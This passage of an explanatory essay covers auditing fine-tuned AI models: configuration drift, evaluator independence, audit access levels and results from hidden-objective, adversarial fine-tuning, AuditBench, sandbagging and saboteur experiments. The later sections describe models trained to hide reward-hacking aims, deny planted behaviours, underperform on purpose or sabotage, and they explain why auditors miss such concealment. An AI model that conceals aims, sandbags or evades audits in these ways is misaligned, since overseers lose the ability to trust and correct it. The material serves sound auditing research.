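Brundage and colleagues also include routing, in which a service sends messages to different models. The hospital's vendor might use the evaluated model during the day and a cheaper one at night. The researchers call changes to such surrounding parts "configuration drift" when they leave an audit's results out of date or incomplete, even when the model itself stays the same. Changes that seem small, such as relaxing a filter's threshold, can substantially alter the risk.

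Retrieved documents and memory vary from patient to patient, so an evaluator cannot record their exact contents in advance. The evaluator can instead record which collection of documents the model uses and what the model is allowed to remember, then test the model with a range of realistic patient histories.

### Is it still the evaluated model?

Any edit the vendor makes to the system prompt after the evaluation creates a configuration that was not tested. Correcting a telephone number is unlikely to affect advice about chest pain, but adding a 60-word limit might cause the model to leave out the instruction to call an ambulance. It is hard to predict which edits are harmless. In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, a formatting instruction brought out misaligned answers that were rare without it. The vendor should therefore retest the model after every edit to the prompt.

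For testing purposes, a compressed version is a different model, even if the vendor keeps the same name. Compression can change nearly every weight slightly, and nobody can tell from the size of those changes which replies will change. A test using only tidy messages could miss the damage, as it would have with the compressed Qwen model.

Swapping a filter doesn't change the model's weights, so a result for the model without its filters still holds, but a result for the complete service no longer does. If the filter only approves or blocks finished replies, the evaluator can run the old and new filters on the same stored replies and examine the ones where they disagree. This takes much less work than repeating the whole evaluation. It doesn't work if the new filter rewrites patients' messages before they reach the model, because the model may then give different replies.

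An update to the base model is the clearest case for a full evaluation. When the base developer releases a new version, the hospital's vendor could attach its old adapter to it. In the earlier notation, the evaluated weights were W + AB, and the new ones would be W₂ + AB. The vendor trained A and B to work with W, so their effect on W₂ is unknown. Training a new adapter would avoid this mismatch but would still produce an untested model. A vendor that relies on a hosted base has less control, since the developer might change the model without changing its name.

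Sometimes the configuration stays the same while its use changes. If the hospital group opens a children's clinic, a test result for adult patients does not cover the new messages. Attackers may also discover better methods. Murdoch and colleagues suggest that advances in criminals' abilities should trigger recertification, and the same reasoning applies to a claim that a model resists misuse.

### A rule for voiding results

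In the hospital example, the claims about the model lapse whenever its configuration changes. This is safe but crude, because even a change of screen colour would void a result about chest pain. Brundage and colleagues propose that each certification list the conditions it depends on and define which changes are material. A material change would flag or downgrade the certification until somebody reviews it. They acknowledge that there is no consensus yet on what should trigger recertification.

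For a fine-tuned model, a reasonable rule is that any change suspends every claim it could affect until the evaluator completes the tests agreed for that type of change. A vendor that thinks a change could not affect a claim has to show why.

| Change | Claims suspended | What restores them |
|---|---|---|
| Base, adapter or numerical precision | All claims about behaviour | A full evaluation |
| System prompt, sampling settings, filters, tools, routing or memory rules | Claims about behaviour that the change could affect | The evaluator's secret stored tests, plus new attacks where the claim concerns misuse |
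| Retrieved documents | Claims about subjects the documents cover | Stored tests on those subjects |
| Screens or billing, with no effect on messages or replies | None | Nothing, but the vendor records the change |
| New patients, a serious failure or a new method of attack | Claims that the new circumstances call into question | Tests designed for those circumstances |

Routing messages to a model that nobody has evaluated would require a full evaluation of that model too. The rule also applies to each of the vendor's claims separately. Editing the system prompt suspends the claim about chest pain, but the claim about the 40,000 training messages still stands because the edit doesn't change what the vendor trained on. A new adapter needs its own claim about training data.

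Vendors may try to make large changes look small. *Assurance and Sustainability* describes how Boeing positioned larger engines on the 737 to avoid redesigning the airframe, because a redesigned 737 would have counted as a new plane and taken much longer to certify. Boeing then added software to correct for the engines' effect on handling. The software relied on a single sensor, and two crashes killed 346 people. A model vendor could similarly add pages of prompt instructions to correct its model's faults instead of retraining it, because a prompt edit needs only the cheaper tests. To prevent this, the rule could require a full evaluation after a fixed number of smaller changes or after six months, whichever comes first.

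Enforcing the rule depends on finding out about changes. Brundage and colleagues recommend automated monitoring of the parts that change fastest and less frequent reviews of slower ones, such as the vendor's management. The buyer also needs technical evidence that the model in use is the one the evaluator tested.

### Would every result be void within weeks?

A vendor that changes something almost every week would not have to start again each time a result is suspended. Running 3,000 stored messages through a model may take only hours, while a full evaluation may take months. This difference matters because Brundage and colleagues say that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and a vendor could object that no result would last long enough to be useful.

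Suppose the hospital's vendor makes 40 changes in a year. Two involve new weights, 14 affect prompts, filters or other surrounding parts, and 24 affect only screens or billing. At the earlier illustrative prices, two full evaluations and 14 automated retests cost $740,000. If five of the 14 changes could weaken the protection of patients' records, five specialists would also each have to repeat 40 hours of attacks after each of those changes. At $150 an hour, that adds $150,000. The total is $890,000, or $89,000 for each of 10 buyers. That is a lot of money for a small vendor's customers, but evaluating all 40 changes in full would cost $12 million.

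The vendor could reduce the cost further by releasing its changes together every three months. The hospital group would keep using the evaluated version until the new one passed. This would work badly for urgent corrections, as it did for security patches under the Common Criteria. If the model recommends a dangerous dose, the vendor should correct it immediately and tell the group that the affected claims are suspended. Nurses could then check replies about medicines until the retest is complete.

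These answers don't fully resolve the objection. Stored tests can miss a new failure, so a claim restored by a retest has weaker support than one backed by a recent full evaluation. The certificate should show the date and type of the last test for each claim. If a vendor changes its product so often that most claims are usually suspended, the hospital group can see this before signing and compare the vendor with others whose products change less often.

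## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

A rule for suspending claims works only if the evaluator applies it even against the vendor's wishes. Under the Common Criteria, the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory. If the hospital's vendor did the same, the laboratory that had to suspend the chest-pain claim would also want the vendor's next contract.

### Why standards might fall

Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008), in *Thinking inside the box*, argue that this arrangement starts a race to the bottom among laboratories. The argument has five steps:

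1. Vendors choose the laboratory and pay it.
2. They prefer laboratories that ask fewer questions, finish sooner and charge less.
3. Strict laboratories therefore lose business.
4. Buyers cannot tell a strict laboratory's certificate from a lenient one's, so a vendor gains nothing by choosing strictness.
5. Laboratories relax their standards to keep their customers, and certificates come to mean less.

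Vendors choose and pay the laboratory under both the Common Criteria and FIPS 140. The claim that they prefer lenient ones is mostly inferred from their incentives, and it doesn't hold for every vendor. A company that wants to find its faults before its customers do has a reason to hire a strict laboratory, and most of the vendors GAO visited said evaluation had improved their development. But Jeff, the former evaluator, said every vendor eventually asked for the minimum changes needed to pass.

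The evidence that evaluators lose business by being strict is weak. Murdoch and colleagues report that laboratories with high standards complain of losing customers, but a laboratory that loses customers over its prices may prefer to blame its standards. Whether buyers can tell strict laboratories from lenient ones depends on what a scheme publishes.

Enforcement can also maintain standards. Government agencies license the laboratories, review their work and can revoke their licences, but Murdoch and colleagues knew of no case in which an agency had revoked one. Drimer and colleagues suspect that agencies fear revocation would undermine confidence in the system or drive evaluation work abroad. The lack of revocations could also mean that agencies correct laboratories privately.

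A rough calculation shows how strong enforcement would have to be. Let *F* be the future fees a laboratory expects from a vendor, and *q* the chance that an unwelcome finding drives the vendor away. Let *p* be the chance that somebody exposes a lenient result, and *L* what exposure would cost the laboratory. A laboratory that cared only about money would report the finding when

*pL* > *qF*

Suppose the hospital's vendor is likely to buy three more evaluations at $300,000 each, and reporting an unwelcome finding gives the laboratory a one in three chance of losing that work. Its expected loss from reporting the finding, *qF*, is then $300,000. If the chance of exposure is 1%, the laboratory stays honest only if exposure would cost it more than $30 million. Real evaluators also have professional pride, so the formula probably exaggerates the danger.

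### The PIN terminals

Drimer and colleagues found a case in which buyers could not even learn which laboratory had done the evaluation. They studied two PIN entry devices (terminals where shoppers insert a bank card and type a PIN), the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. They bought both online for less than $20 each.

Both models had passed Visa's evaluation, which required a terminal to meet at least one of four conditions. One condition was that planting a device to steal PINs would take more than ten hours or cost more than $25,000. The Ingenico had also passed what APACS, the British banks' trade association, called a Common Criteria evaluation.

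The terminals protected the banks' cryptographic keys fairly well, but the customer's PIN and card details passed between card and terminal unencrypted. On the Ingenico, the researchers could push a bent paperclip through a hole inside the rear compartment for optional extras and touch the wire that carried the data. On the Dione, they drilled a hole 0.8 mm wide and inserted a needle. They repeated the attack in a London shop for a BBC programme and captured a journalist's card details and PIN without setting off the terminal's tamper detection. A thief could have used those details to make a working magnetic-strip copy of the card.

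The researchers asked who had evaluated the terminals and requested the reports. APACS refused to name the laboratory or the country that had licensed it, and said the evaluations had to be done under non-disclosure agreements. GCHQ, the intelligence agency responsible for the British Common Criteria scheme, replied that the Ingenico terminal had been "evaluated" but never certified, which meant that no certification body had checked the laboratory's work. GCHQ objected only when somebody falsely used the word "certified". According to Murdoch and colleagues, vendors falsely claimed certification anyway.

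This is strong evidence that buyers could not judge the laboratory, but weaker evidence that the laboratory was lenient to please a customer. Drimer and colleagues thought the requirements might have been impossible to meet, because a thin circuit slipped into the card slot could probably read the same data in any cheap, compact terminal. APACS denied that the evaluations were defective and said tampering was harder than the researchers claimed.

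Both sides had financial interests. The banks had saved perhaps $1 on each of 70 million accounts by issuing cards that could not encrypt a PIN. Murdoch worked part-time for Cronto, and the paper cites Cronto's phone software when discussing a possible remedy. But film showed that the attack worked, regardless of who stood to gain from it.

The banks did not make the terminals, but they approved the list from which shops bought them, so in principle they could have insisted on strict tests. However, they often blamed cardholders for fraud, which gave them less reason to be strict. The hospital group could face a similar temptation, because patients would suffer most from bad medical advice. An evaluator who answers to the buyer will protect patients only to the extent that injuring them also harms the buyer.

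### When the buyer does the evaluating

The Orange Book aligned these interests better. The NSA evaluated products for a government that would use them to protect its own secrets. It lost no income if a dissatisfied vendor left, and it was willing to disappoint even companies as large as IBM.

Evaluators who do not depend on vendors' fees have less reason to hurry, and the NSA's Orange Book evaluations often took years. Although the NSA was independent, it rated Windows NT in a configuration that few customers used. Murdoch and colleagues accept that the move to commercial laboratories made economic sense. They suggest that manufacturers should perhaps have less freedom to choose the laboratory when people other than the system's owner have to rely on the result.

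### A trial with pollution auditors

The best evidence on what happens when auditors no longer depend on the companies they audit comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state's environmental regulator for *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The state required many industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution and report the results, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

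The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a different system for two years. Each of those plants got a randomly chosen auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements to check them. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. Plants responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters cut the most.

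The trial therefore supports the argument's conclusion as well as its premises. False reports were common where companies chose and paid their auditors, and changing the incentives made them much rarer. The trial cannot show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together. In the formula, random assignment and central payment lowered *q*, while repeat measurements raised *p*.

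Pollution is also easier to check than a model's behaviour. Technicians with working instruments should get similar readings from the same chimney, but clinicians may disagree about whether a reply was dangerous. The result applies best to narrow claims with clear scoring, such as whether the model referred a patient with chest pain to emergency care.

### Privacy seals on websites

A certifier can also do badly because of who applies. Anderson and Moore's figures on malicious websites came from the economist Benjamin Edelman, who studied seals that websites display to show they handle customers' data responsibly. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman blamed lax checks by TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, for the high share of untrustworthy sites among those with its seal.

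Edelman compared existing sites rather than assigning seals at random, so the study does not show that payment corrupted TRUSTe's judgement. Businesses also paid for the Better Business Bureau's seal, but the Bureau vetted applicants more carefully, and sites with its seal did not show the same pattern. A certificate can therefore still have value when the applicant pays for it, though much depends on how hard it is to get.

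### The market for AI audits in 2026

Most formal outside assessments of AI models follow the pattern that worried these researchers. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims rely entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by assessors they select. Academics also test models sold to the public, as Arbabi and Kerschbaum did with DeepSeek, so "entirely" is an overstatement. But they have only the access that any customer has.

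Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* describes many assessors as small organisations that can easily become dependent on the companies whose products they examine. One large client may provide much of such an assessor's annual income, so *F* is large compared with everything else the assessor has to lose. Some groups avoid this dependence. In the comments on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a representative of Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, says that losing its official relationships with developers would be unwelcome but would not threaten its existence.

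Brundage and colleagues conclude that even the best outside assessments lack features standard in more established industries. Brundage leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that campaigns for independent audits of frontier companies. Their proposal also requires auditors to have deep, secure access to non-public information, so a financially independent auditor who sees only what the company chooses to show would not qualify.

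### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use.
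- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor, and oversees the response.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a step towards self-regulation but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

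In December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that they have no deadline for completing an audit. The auditor's job has also become less clear. The accord calls for an assessment of the company's controls, but the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* refers to an auditor who will "monitor model safety". An auditor could confirm that a company's controls work without testing how its model answers patients.

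Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, identifies a larger gap in the accord, which does not specify who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire a firm that had helped design its controls and give it a narrow scope, another could hire a demanding firm with no ties to it, and both would have kept their promise. The gap is real, although Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would probably benefit from stricter rules about who may do the work.

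The hospital group gets little direct help from the accord, because its vendor is not a signatory.

### The case for letting vendors pay

A laboratory under contract to the vendor can receive the weights, the training data and a private copy of the service, none of which an outsider can get without the vendor's cooperation. Confidentiality terms in the contract make the vendor willing to share them. The laboratory can also start before release, when faults are easier to fix. An evaluator that buyers hire after launch may get no more than an ordinary account.

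The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for frontier developers, says that few organisations can rigorously assess frontier models, and that the lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare. A developer may know better than a government office which of these organisations understands a particular risk. The Forum also says that its members may bring in assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful results, but it has an interest in its members keeping control of both.

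Some scholars want governments to license private verifiers that would compete for developers' business. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* explains and criticises their reasoning. The scholars argue that legislators understand frontier systems less well than the companies building them and that fixed rules cannot keep up with the technology, whereas private verifiers are closer to it and competition would keep them competent. But if developers choose their verifiers, competition rewards verifiers for giving developers what they want, and some developers will want an easy pass.

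These are good reasons for vendors to cooperate with evaluators and bear the cost, but weaker reasons for letting vendors choose them. Customers pay for the evaluation in any case, because the vendor recovers its cost through the price. The problem comes mainly from the vendor's power to hire a different evaluator next time, so a scheme could charge vendors a fee without giving them that power.

### Comparing the remedies

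Each remedy changes a different part of the laboratory's calculation.

| Remedy | What it changes | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| An overseer that inspects auditors | Raises the chance and cost of being caught | The overseer may be reluctant to punish |
| Accreditation | Excludes unqualified assessors | A qualified assessor can still be lenient |
| Pooled funding | Ends direct payment by the vendor | The vendor may still choose the assessor |
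| Random assignment | Removes the reward for pleasing the vendor | The assessor may lack the right expertise |
| A clearinghouse | Can combine all of the above | Vendors may stay out if joining is voluntary |
| Buyers commissioning tests jointly | Makes the assessor answer to its users | Some buyers may not pay, and the vendor may refuse access |
| Compulsory liability insurance | Makes an insurer pay for poor assessments | Harm that leads to no claim costs the insurer nothing |

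American companies choose and pay their own financial auditors, but since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s a separate board has inspected the firms that audit listed companies. A similar board for AI evaluators would help only if it used its powers, but the Common Criteria bodies may never have withdrawn a licence.

Desai proposes that accreditation require minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, published methods and independent quality reviews. These would make a lenient assessment easier to spot. But a national body had licensed the unnamed laboratory in the PIN terminal case, and shoppers could learn nothing from that licence about the quality of the laboratory's work. Strict entry rules can also protect established firms from competition, and Desai acknowledges that smaller developers must be able to afford the process.

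The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign auditors to audits as a neutral intermediary. This is close to the system that worked in Gujarat, except that the plants there could not opt out. If participation is voluntary, the vendors with the most to hide have the most reason to stay away. Buyers could still learn something from a vendor's absence if joining were cheap and most sound vendors joined.

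Random assignment is hard when there are few qualified assessors. A clearinghouse that sent the hospital's model to a computer security laboratory might get an honest report from people who lack the clinical knowledge to recognise a heart attack. It would have to choose at random among laboratories with clinical expertise. If there were only three, each would probably be assigned to the same vendor again, so it would still have some reason to stay on good terms with that vendor.

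AI Frontiers' essay recommends compulsory liability insurance because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own capital, so it has a strong reason to choose a careful assessor. Insurance works less well for harm that nobody traces to the model. If the model tells a patient to rest, for example, the patient may arrive at hospital a day late and never learn that the advice was wrong, so the insurer would receive no claim.

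Drimer and colleagues proposed rewarding outsiders who find vulnerabilities in equipment that the public has to rely on. Each vulnerability would earn $10,000 if the product was evaluated at EAL3 and $100,000 if it was evaluated at EAL4. The bodies that license laboratories would pay, so careless laboratories would cost their own regulators money. For a model, such a reward suits a claim that it resists misuse, because one successful attack disproves the claim. It suits a claim about a failure rate less well, because anyone can eventually find one bad reply.

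Buyers can also organise their own tests, but if four of the vendor's 10 customers decline to share the cost of a $300,000 evaluation and wait to hear the result, the other six pay $50,000 each instead of $30,000, and some of them may drop out. The customers could make a joint evaluation a condition of buying, which would also make it harder for the vendor to refuse access. But as the banks' conduct showed, a group of buyers protects the public only if its members bear some of the losses.

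Changing who chooses and pays the evaluator does not broaden a test that is too narrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most important risks and protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

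Without a clearinghouse, the hospital group could still copy much of the Gujarat system. It could choose the laboratory itself, have the vendor pay a fixed fee in advance whatever the result, and receive the report directly. It could then ask clinicians from elsewhere to rescore a random 300 of the 3,000 test replies. If the laboratory had passed 10 dangerous replies, the clinicians would have about a 65% chance of seeing at least one, and if it had passed 50, they would almost certainly see one. The group could repeat the check cheaply after each retest, provided the laboratory keeps every reply and the vendor agrees to let outsiders read them.

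## How much access a check needs

An evaluator that answers to the buyer can still miss a dangerous fault if the vendor gives it too little access. A laboratory that can only send messages to the hospital's model can count the model's mistakes about chest pain, but it is unlikely to guess that one clinic's header triggers bad advice. Vendors often refuse to share the data that would reveal this, so the hospital group needs to know which claims each kind of access helps to check.

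### Five kinds of access

With black-box access, a laboratory can measure how often a failure occurs in ordinary use, if the vendor lets it send thousands of messages. It can also test whether attackers with only a patient's access succeed. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, because the replies are direct evidence of how the system behaves in practice. Queries to the live service also test the vendor's instructions and filters, which inspecting the weights would not.

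If the laboratory can also query the base model, it can tell which faults came from fine-tuning. It can also use model diffing to search for differences between the two models without specifying in advance what they might be. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* presents two methods. The first exaggerates the differences between the two models' scores for possible next words, to reveal words that the fine-tuned model has learned to favour but rarely produces. The second requires access to both models' weights, and keeps only the strongest direction of change between them. Because the hospital's vendor trained an adapter, the difference between the weights is the product AB from the earlier notation.

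With access to the fine-tuning data, the laboratory can see what the model learned from. If 900 of the vendor's 40,000 training messages began with the same header, the laboratory could find them, read the replies, and put that header on its own test messages.

With access to the weights and internal computations (white-box access), the laboratory can calculate which small changes to a message would most alter the reply, and so find ways past the safeguards faster. It can also look for internal activity associated with deception. Finally, it can train a copy further to see whether a hidden ability appears, as Hubinger proposes for models that conceal what they can do.

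Finally, training records and staff interviews can show what the vendor did before it submitted the model. For example, the vendor may have trained 27 versions and discarded 26, or noticed that the model gave bad advice about medicines and patched the problem by adding a line to the instructions.

| Access | Ordinary use | Deliberate misuse | Hidden or conditional aims | How the vendor trained the model |
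|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Measures the failure rate | Tests attacks by people with a user's access | Tests only the cues the evaluator thinks of | Almost nothing |
| Base model as well | Shows whether fine-tuning changed the rate | Shows whether fine-tuning weakened the safeguards | Points to behaviour that fine-tuning added | Hints at what the data contained |
| Fine-tuning data | Shows which kinds of message need more tests | Suggests weak points to attack | Suggests cues to test | Lets the evaluator check the vendor's description |
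| Weights and internal computations | Adds little | Makes attacks faster and stronger | Can give leads, but also false alarms | Adds little without the data |
| Records and staff | Reveals discarded results | Reveals weaknesses the vendor already knew about | Reveals what the vendor suspected or removed | Helps confirm that the vendor used this data |

The usual labels for access are too vague for a contract. Researchers often use "grey-box" to mean partial access to a model's internal workings. But *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it to mean access to logs, standing instructions and records of tool use, but not the weights or training data. A business that runs another company's model usually has this level of access. The hospital group has even less, because its vendor keeps the instructions and most of the logs. It should therefore list the specific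 items it needs instead of asking for a type of access.

The list should include time. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) treat time as a separate part of access, alongside the model and information about it. They report that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model and repeat any that give odd results.

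### The case against relying on queries

The best-known argument for deeper access comes from Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. It has four main parts:

1. A model can receive far more possible inputs than anyone could test. Evaluators have to guess which ones matter, and they miss failures that lie outside the usual test sets.
2. Someone who sees only the finished service cannot study its parts separately. A filter may be hiding a fault in the model, for example, and the fault will reappear if the vendor changes the filter.
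3. A developer that knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without correcting the cause.
4. With the weights, data and records, evaluators can use methods that queries do not allow, including stronger attacks, inspection of internal activity, and tests aimed at weaknesses in the training data.

Casper and colleagues conclude that an audit report should always state what access the auditors had, and that more thorough audits need more access.

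The first three points are hard to dispute. The model that Dubiński and colleagues trained on recipes passed all the usual questions but failed when the subject was fishing, as expected from the first point. The fourth point is less certain. Deeper access allows auditors to use more methods, but experiments are needed to show whether they then find more faults, and researchers have since run several.

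### The search for a hidden objective

In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training scored its answers, and to conceal this aim when asked. They then gave the model to four teams that did not know its aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) adds that the team that could only send queries did not find it, while access to the weights and training data led to success.

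This supports Casper and colleagues, but only one team was limited to queries, and it may have been less skilled or less lucky than the others. The result also doesn't show how much the weights and the training data each helped.

Anthropic later repeated the exercise with AI agents, which researchers can restart as often as they like. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), a single agent found the aim in 13% of attempts. Agents often fixed on an early theory and stopped looking for others. When many agents worked in parallel and another process combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. In one successful search, an agent inspected the model's internal activity, guessed that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by questioning it.

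Tools for reading the model's internal activity and for searching its training data by meaning were both key to the agents' success. But the researchers had also used this exercise to develop the agents, so the agents may do worse on an unfamiliar model.

### An agent that audits fine-tuned models

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the hospital group's problem. It tested whether an AI agent could detect malicious fine-tuning in a set of eight models produced by published attacks and five produced by ordinary fine-tuning. The attacks were hard to spot because ordinary content filters did not flag the training data, and several of the attacked models gave mostly safe answers to standard harmful requests.

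The agent, a version of Claude, could use up to six tools. It could read individual training examples, get a summary of the whole dataset, question the fine-tuned model and its base model, run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, adapt that benchmark to what it had learned from the data, and write short programs. It then gave the model a risk score from 0 to 10. Egler and colleagues ran 20 audits of each model with each set of tools, for a total of more than 1,400. They then set the alarm threshold so that no more than 1% of audits of the ordinary models raised an alarm.

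| What the agent could use | Audits of malicious models that raised the alarm |
|---|---|
| Questions to the fine-tuned model and its base | 1.4% |
| Standard benchmark | 19.4% |
| Fine-tuning data | 23.1% |
| Questions, data and standard benchmark | 35.6% |
| Questions, data and adapted benchmark | 47.7% |
| All six tools | 56.2% |

Questioning the two models was almost useless by itself. After reading the data, the agent could ask questions that brought out the bad behaviour. With all six tools, and without access to any weights, it caught each of the eight malicious models in at least some audits.

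More access did not always improve the score. Reading the data and questioning the models caught 20.3%, slightly less than reading the data alone, and one combination of four tools caught only 4.2%. Better tools also helped the agent find weaknesses in the ordinary models. These counted as false alarms, so the experimenters had to raise the threshold for flagging a model. Some of the alarms were justified. One ordinary model, tuned on a language with little training data, occasionally complied with harmful requests. A finding like that would be useful to the hospital group, whose vendor is more likely to be careless than malicious. Egler and colleagues describe unintended, subtle losses of safety as a remaining challenge.

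### What the detection rate means for a buyer

The value of a 56.2% detection rate with 1% false alarms depends on how many models are bad. Suppose buyers have 1,000 fine-tuned models audited, 50 of which are bad. The agent would catch about 28 of the bad models and miss the other 22. It would also flag about 10 of the 950 sound models.

About three quarters of the flagged models would be bad, so a flag would be a good reason to investigate. A pass would be much less informative, lowering the chance that a model is bad from 5% to about 2.3% (22 in 962).

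The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. It is based on 100 audits of only five ordinary models, so a single false alarm amounts to 1%. Even if those audits were independent, the true rate could be nearly 5%. The detection rate also depends heavily on allowing that one alarm. The agent with all its tools caught only 6.2% of the malicious models when the experimenters allowed no false alarms, and 60.1% when they allowed a 5% rate. In the example, the 5% setting would catch 30 bad models and flag about 48 sound ones, so most alarms would be false.

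Combining several audits may help more than adding tools. Egler and colleagues tested a senior agent that read the results of ten separate audits before reaching its own view. It caught 49.4% of the malicious models with no false alarms, using only questions and the training data, while a single agent with the same tools caught 5.6%. The hospital group would probably do better with ten short audits that use the training data than with one long audit that doesn't.

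### Whether access to the weights helps

AuditBench is a larger comparison between questioning a model and looking inside it. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of a Llama model to each show one of 14 behaviours that it would not admit to, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, and used one of two methods to train the model to deny it, which gave 56 models.

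An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, making ten guesses at the hidden behaviour each time. With ordinary conversation alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of attempts. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%, and none needed the weights. They used a helper model to write many varied prompts that made the target continue a text, write a user's next message, or begin its answer with particular words.

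Tools that read or altered the models' internal activity did worse. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models trained more effectively to deny their faults. One tool, meant to make models more honest, led them to admit to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on those. On the hardest group, no tool of any kind beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points.

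In one behaviour that resembled conditional misalignment, the model praised all work by Anthropic's researchers but judged other people's work normally. The investigator rarely noticed this in conversation, and none of the internal tools helped. When a tool made the model write messages as the user, many of the imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. A laboratory could test the hospital's model the same way, by having it write patients' messages and checking whether the clinic's header appears. The laboratory would need to control the raw text that goes into the model, which an ordinary customer account may not allow.

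These results weaken the case for demanding the weights, but they don't refute it. The investigator was a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable ones to make better use of the tools. The investigator also had no access to the training data, which helped Egler's agent a lot. Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behavior, so the success rates don't measure how often the investigator would wrongly flag a model without one.

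False accusations were a serious problem in a test by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. In Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately did badly on tests of ability. A second team spent 160 hours of work trying to identify which ones, using queries and tools that read internal activity. It wrongly accused all three sound models and missed one of the other two, so it classified only one of the five correctly. The tools that read internal activity gave better evidence than the models' replies did, but they also reacted to harmless quirks, such as double negatives, that the first team had added.

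When the second team could also train the models, it got two of the five right. Further analysis showed that training on a single correct answer was enough to restore the hidden abilities, as Hubinger's argument would suggest, but it sometimes improved the sound models too. White-box access was therefore better for removing this kind of concealment than for proving it had been there. The test involved one team and few models, so it is weak evidence of how often auditors would fail in general.

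Auditors do much better when a model doesn't try to hide. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a person and an auditing agent examined five models, three of which Anthropic had trained to sabotage it openly. The person and the agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two sound models.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that the evidence is so mixed because the best kind of access depends on the question. They trained small programs to act as auditors and varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make, and how much of a model's internal activity it could see. More queries and larger auditors helped more than seeing internal activity when the task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Seeing internal activity was decisive for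 detecting whether a developer had swapped a model's real answer for its answer to a different input. It also helped auditors detect lies by language models, though deeper access did not always help with kinds of lie they had not trained on. The first two tasks used small, simple models, so those results may not apply to a model that answers patients.

Whether the hospital group's model fails on fewer than 0.1% of chest-pain messages is a statistical question, like the first. A laboratory with $50,000 to answer it should buy more test messages and more of the clinicians' time. To check the claim about cues, the laboratory should seek the fine-tuning data first. The weights would also be useful if the vendor will provide them. Even complete access cannot settle the broader claim that a model has no hidden aims, because theory shows that some planted behaviour can escape a full inspection.

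### The four AI Assurance Levels

Auditors need a way to tell buyers how much they could examine. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier companies. Each level lets the auditor take less on trust than the one before.

| Level | Time and access | What it can still miss | Rough cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, with queries to several versions and some internal information | Deliberate concealment, and faults that take skill to bring out | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already feasible |
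| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with some internal activity, part of the training data, and staff interviews | Sophisticated fraud, and problems in areas the auditor did not sample | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, given investment |
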